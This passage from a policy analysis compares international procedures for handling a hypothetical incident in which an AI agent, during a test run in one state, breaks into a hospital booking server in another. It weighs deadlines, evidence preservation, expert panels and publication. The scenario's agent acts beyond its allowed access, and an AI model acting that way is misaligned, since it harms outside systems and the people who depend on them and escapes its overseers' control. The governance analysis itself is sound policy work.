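If State A were an EU member, the European Commission could deal with the developer directly, and State B's opinion that nothing was reportable would have no legal weight. The developer could still argue that a nine-hour failure was not a "serious incident", or that the law does not cover tests. Blaming the contractor would probably not excuse a failure to report, because the duty falls on the developer. But it might help the developer contest a fine, since the Commission has to show that the developer was at least negligent.

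Under the Health Regulations model, a technical body could have questioned State B before State A complained, based on a credible newspaper report. State B would have 24 hours to reply. If it denied everything and refused help with assessing the risk, and the danger was great enough, the body could tell other states that the denial was unconfirmed. Hospitals elsewhere could then check their own servers. But the body could not search the developer's offices or order anyone to pay for the damage.

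Under the Annex 13 model, from aviation, the process would start with an investigation rather than an accusation. The state where an accident happens normally leads, but it isn't obvious where this one happened, because the booking system failed in State A and the test ran in State B. Air accident investigators usually have the wreckage in their own territory, but if A led, it would have the damaged server and not the agent's log. B could send the developer's and contractor's engineers as advisers to its representative, and could attach its objections to the final report.

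| Procedure | Who can start it | First deadline | Who decides | Default outcome | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Any party | 36 hours to acknowledge | The United States and China together | No inspection or finding | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force |
| Chemical weapons model | Any party | 10 days to answer, or 12 hours to stop an inspection | A council of governments | Inspection goes ahead, but no breach is found | Loss of voting and other rights |
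| Iran deal model | Any participant | 15 days for talks | The accuser, then the Security Council | Sanctions return | Sanctions |
| US–China channel | Either government | None | Nobody | Each side keeps its own account | None |
| EU procedure | The Commission | 5 days for the developer to report a serious breach | The Commission, subject to the courts | The developer's account stands | Fine, restriction or recall |
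| Health Regulations model | The technical body | 24 hours to answer | The technical body | The denial stands, perhaps with a warning | Warning to other states |
| Annex 13 model | The state where it happened | 30 days for basic facts | Investigators | Report appears with objections attached | Safety recommendations |

### Speed or accuracy

A forum that had to rule on 2 June would have little evidence beyond State A's alarm and what the developer had told State B overnight. Within a month, investigators could compare the agent's log with the server's and find out whether the update alone would have crashed the system.

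Waiting is risky because evidence disappears. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might protect privacy by storing verification data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if nothing looks wrong. That would ruin A's case, since 12 days passed between the break-in and the complaint, and the Medicare breach took far longer to come to light.

Cost is a weak reason to delete the data so soon. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing it for a month adds on the order of 0.01 percent to the cost of running a large model, so three months should add less than 0.1 percent. Privacy is a stronger reason, because a hospital's conversations with a model may include medical records. An agreement could require longer storage only for agents that can reach the internet during tests, since those tests should involve little patient data unless something has gone wrong.

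The first step should therefore be an order to preserve records, because that does the least harm if the alarm is false. A technical body could issue the order to the developer, the contractor and A's own health service within hours, on fairly weak evidence, and leave the question of blame for several weeks. None of the seven procedures does quite this. Several set deadlines for a government to answer, but those don't stop the contractor from deleting its files in the meantime.

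If the agent were still breaking into hospitals, the body would have to order the developer to switch it off, even on weak evidence. Briefly pausing one agent is much easier to justify than pausing all of a country's AI computing.

### Political or technical judges

Engineers should decide whether the agent crashed the booking system. A council of ambassadors would have to rely on its advisers, and some members would vote with their allies whatever the advisers found. In a 1985 arms-control study that Baker and colleagues quote, Krass wanted a commission of experts to deal "promptly and objectively" with ambiguities and technical violations.

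Relying on experts does not remove the politics, however. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers whether a council of experts should decide when limits on AI development can end. Governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts, and might refuse to join an agreement that bound them to the experts' judgement. One alternative is to ask the experts narrower questions.

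This division of decisions would also work for incidents. A panel could decide whether the agent's commands stopped the booking system, but not whether the incident was "serious", because that depends on how much disruption governments are willing to tolerate. Lawyers could decide whether the developer was responsible for its contractor. Governments would still choose the penalty, since they would have to carry it out, but they could not vote on what the logs contained.

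Even a narrow question needs evidence that both sides accept. Finke points out that a condition can be clear on paper while proof that every government trusts is hard to produce. If State B believes A forged its server logs, the panel's qualifications won't matter much. Each side could reduce this problem by depositing a digital fingerprint of its logs with the technical body on the first day. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so later edits would be obvious, but a log forged before the deposit would still pass.

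### Secrecy or publication

Finke also gives a reason to publish findings. If governments cannot switch off each other's AI infrastructure, a great power will face few material penalties for breaking an agreement, and its main reason to comply will be its reputation. Keeping the finding secret would remove most of that incentive and leave other hospitals open to the same attack.

Governments and companies also have some good reasons for secrecy. Criminals could use a detailed report to break into A's server before anyone repairs it. The agent's log might reveal how the developer trains its models. State B may also find it easier to admit a mistake in private.

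Delaying publication would meet most of these objections. The technical body could keep the details confidential for, say, 30 days while the health service repaired its server and the developer disconnected its tests. It would then publish its answer to each question, but not the logs. Parties with hospitals at risk should get a private warning sooner. The developer might still object that even a short public answer damages its business, but a good reputation is worth protecting partly because accurate findings can harm it.

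### One forum or two

State A wants to know why its booking system failed and wants a ruling that State B should have reported the break-in. A single forum could use the same evidence for both questions. It would also prevent State B from telling an incident panel that the case was a legal dispute and then telling a compliance council that it was only a technical accident.

The number of incidents is a strong argument for having two procedures. OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations after it searched its records in 2026. A council of governments could not hold a formal hearing on every incident, and most would not warrant one. A standing incident panel could deal with them quickly and refer to the council only those where a party seemed to have broken a rule.

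As in air accident investigations, the contractor's engineers would also speak more freely to a panel that could not punish anyone. One secretariat could store the logs for both forums, so that nobody had to collect them twice. The panel would need the power to refer a case to the other forum on its own initiative, because State B would otherwise have a strong reason to keep the case with the panel.

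Suppose the panel reports in July that the update crashed the booking system and that the agent had only opened a list of file names. State A would lose its claim about the failure, but the report would confirm that the agent got in. The council would then need to decide only whether State B had to report a break-in that did no damage, and the two governments could argue that question from the text of the treaty.
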